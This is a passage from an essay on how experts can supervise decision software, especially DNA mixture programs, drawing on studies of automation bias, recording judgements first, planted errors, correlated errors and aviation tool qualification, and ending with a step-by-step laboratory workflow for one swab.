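His argument about legitimacy applies even when reviewers are good at their jobs, because a skilled reviewer may only make a tool with an unjust purpose harder to oppose. This objection is serious for some police uses of facial recognition but weaker for DNA software, since few people object to finding out whose DNA is on a gun.

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that tools that are nearly always right are the hardest to supervise, because people stop watching them. They would generally keep a tool out of high-stakes decisions unless it was significantly better than a human expert. They would also divide the work so that nobody's only job is to watch a machine. They approved of a program that New Zealand's accident compensation scheme was planning in 2018, which could accept simple injury claims but not decline any, leaving the rest to staff.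 A mistake by the program might lead the scheme to pay a claim it shouldn't have, but would not leave an injured person without compensation.

DNA laboratories can't copy this arrangement, because a wrong inclusion may help convict an innocent person and a wrong exclusion may help a guilty one go free. The software probably meets the requirement that a tool be better than an expert for complex mixtures, which laboratories interpreted so inconsistently by eye. But a program can be better on average and still do badly on one kind of sample, such as a mixture of relatives' DNA, so a laboratory would have to apply the requirement to each kind separately.

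### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

If an expert writes down her own answer first, the tool can't influence what she notices in the evidence. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers. Those who saw it immediately reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

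For the findings that radiologists usually agree about, the researchers also compared accuracy:

| Radiologists' accuracy | AI shown immediately | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. These differences are small enough to be chance, but if they are real, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Answering first took no more time on average, but the radiologists who did so changed only 5% of their answers that conflicted with the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

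*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 doctors, also found no clear benefit from answering first. Doctors scored 85% when a chatbot gave its opinion first, 82% when they answered first and then consulted it, and 75% without it. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the chatbot's opinion first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

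In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers had influenced its analysis, which would make it much less useful as a second opinion.

Asking experts how sure they are may also help. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose answers differed from the AI's switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident, and 35.9% of the time when they had been most confident. This makes sense if confident people are more often right.

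Having people answer before they see the tool's advice doesn't always work, nor do other methods of making them think before they accept it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective methods frustrating.

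The best reason for experts to record their judgement before seeing the tool's output may be that nobody can otherwise tell whether they agreed with the tool or gave in to it. With a few hundred of these records, and the correct answers for some of the cases, an employer could find out how often the tool changes experts' minds and whether they are right to change them.

### Planting known errors

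Airport security staff search X-rays of luggage for weapons that are rarely there. Many countries therefore require a system that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into images of real bags. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who spots one learns immediately that it was fake, and anyone whose monthly results fall below a set standard has to retrain.

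An employer could plant errors in a decision tool's output to measure q, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Planted errors also give experts such as endoscopists and bail judges feedback they rarely get. Zerilli and colleagues liked the idea because planted errors make a reliable tool seem less reliable, so people keep watching it.

Experts' own sense of how carefully they are checking is a poor substitute for testing them with planted errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, and many were highly confident when they did. Planted errors are therefore most useful when they trigger no warning.

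The errors also have to be realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners rated 600 of the fake threat images used at airports and judged that about a quarter had visible artefacts. A screener could learn to spot these artefacts without getting better at finding guns.

A small laboratory would also struggle to plant enough errors. Even if its analysts caught all 30 planted errors, the laboratory could be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted result reaches a court.

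### Other assumptions, other programs and explanations

An expert can also run the tool with different assumptions or try a second tool. She should choose the runs before she sees any results and report all of them, so that she doesn't keep re-running the software until its output matches her opinion.

A second program is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two programs each give the wrong answer to 5% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of questions. But if the programs share half their errors, both will be wrong on at least 2.5%, ten times as many, and comparing their answers won't reveal those errors. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors. Two DNA programs might share fewer errors because their developers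 chose different models of the peaks, but a mistake in the analyst's inputs would still affect both.

Explanations may be an easier remedy to provide, but a plausible explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For instance, marking a route through a maze helps people check it, because following the route to see whether it hits a wall is quicker than finding one.

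A useful explanation from DNA software might show the proposed genotypes drawn over the peaks, so that an analyst could quickly see if the main contributor's alleles didn't fit the tallest peaks. An accurate description of how the random search works wouldn't help her check the result.

Even a well-designed display may help less than people expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that listed the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

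### Practice, time and authority

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising automation weakens the skills that supervision requires. They recommend rotating staff, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their skills through practice. This is a position paper rather than a trial, and the evidence of lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. Practice is still a reasonable precaution, because experts can work through old cases with known answers, which puts no one at risk and mainly takes up their time.

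*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes periodically testing how many planted faults reviewers can find without help. It also concludes that an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine isn't reviewing its output. That conclusion is too strong if the machine is rarely wrong.

Reviewers also need enough time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or on the system's known weaknesses. An employer who can't give reviewers more time could tell them which cases to check first.

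Faas and colleagues also cite four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control and the right motives. The power to intervene can do harm without the other three, as most of the bail judges' overrides did.

One way to limit the harm is to let a reviewer send a doubtful case for a second look instead of changing the answer herself. In the example with the $5,000 errors, she would rightly flag 0.8% of cases and wrongly flag 0.98%. If a second look costs $100 and always gets the right answer, the flags cost $1.78 a case on average and save $40. A review that lost $9 a case would now save about $38, although the reviewer is no better at spotting errors. (A second look that is always right is a generous assumption.)

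### How aviation decides which tools need scrutiny

Engineers who write software for aircraft use other programs to generate and test it. A fault in one of those programs could end up in the aircraft. The DO-330 standard therefore sets out tool qualification, a formal process for establishing that a program is fit for a particular job. Tan explains that the level of qualification depends on how the tool could affect the software and how critical that software is.

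Tool qualification has five levels. The strictest is for a tool that could introduce an error into software whose failure might bring down an aircraft, and the lightest is for a tool that could only fail to detect an error. In the most critical software, a testing tool needs a stricter level if engineers use its results to justify skipping other checks. A tool doesn't need qualification if engineers verify everything it produces.

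This is a better way to decide how much scrutiny a program needs than asking whether it is just a tool. A benefits office's spreadsheet with only four weights would need careful scrutiny if officers used it to refuse claims without opening the files, while a far more complicated program that sorts the office's post would need very little.

The same program can also need more scrutiny for some uses than for others. If an analyst has already worked out a clear two-person mixture and runs STRmix to confirm it, she is likely to notice a serious error. If she runs it on a faint four-person mixture, the likelihood ratio for the faintest contributor may go to court without anyone being able to check it. Under the aviation approach, the program would need much stronger evidence behind it for the faint mixture, whereas under the "just a tool" argument both uses would need the same scrutiny.

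DNA laboratories do validate their software, but Tan points out that validation evidence is not in itself formal qualification. Aviation rules would also be hard to copy exactly, because engineers know which part of the aircraft their software will run, while a laboratory may not know whether a swab will be a minor detail or the whole case against someone. It would be safer for the laboratory to assume that the whole case will depend on the swab.

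### One swab, from start to finish

Before a laboratory accepts samples such as a swab from the grip of a gun, it should test its software on mixtures of known composition, as is already standard. It should also refuse the kinds of sample on which the software did badly, which laboratories don't always do.

The analyst reads the graph without seeing the suspect's profile, which is widely accepted practice. She writes down that there are probably three contributors and possibly four. Most laboratories already require analysts to record the number at this stage. She could also record the main contributor's alleles and each person's rough share of the DNA, which would give her something definite to compare with the program's output.

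A colleague who knows the case then tells her whether any of the people who might have touched the gun are related. Because she has already recorded her first count, this information can't influence it, but she can still correct the number if necessary. The analyst in the Ortiz case had no chance to make such a correction.

The laboratory's rules tell her to run STRmix with both three and four contributors. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 40,000 with three and 900 with four. Under North Carolina's thresholds, the first would be an inclusion and the second inconclusive. If she had run only the three-person version, nobody would have known how much the result depended on her count. Many laboratories already allow analysts to try more than one number. These rules require it whenever the number is in doubt, and require her to report both ratios. When a result is this sensitive to the count, running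 a second program would also be worthwhile, but that is not standard.

Next, she compares the program's genotypes and proportions with her notes and checks the diagnostic figures, as laboratory manuals already require. If something is wrong, she can run the program again, but she keeps every run and explains in the report why she replaced one. SWGDAM already tells laboratories to have a policy on which of these records to keep. She can also call the sample inconclusive, and her manager shouldn't count that against her.

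A second analyst then counts the contributors from the graph, without seeing the first analyst's answer or either ratio. Analysts at the same laboratory tend to make the same mistakes, so the laboratory occasionally sends a sample elsewhere for another count. Both analysts also spend a few hours each month separating old two-person mixtures by hand. If the laboratory's protocol forbids this in real cases, practice samples may be their only chance to keep the skill.

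Finally, the quality manager plants results with known errors among the real cases that analysts review. A laboratory that handles 1,500 mixtures a year might plant 30, which would take 60 hours a year to review at two hours each. Routine proficiency tests already measure whether analysts reach the right conclusion about known samples, but the planted files would measure whether they notice when the software's output is wrong. The quality manager keeps a list of the planted files and withdraws each one before the laboratory issues a report.
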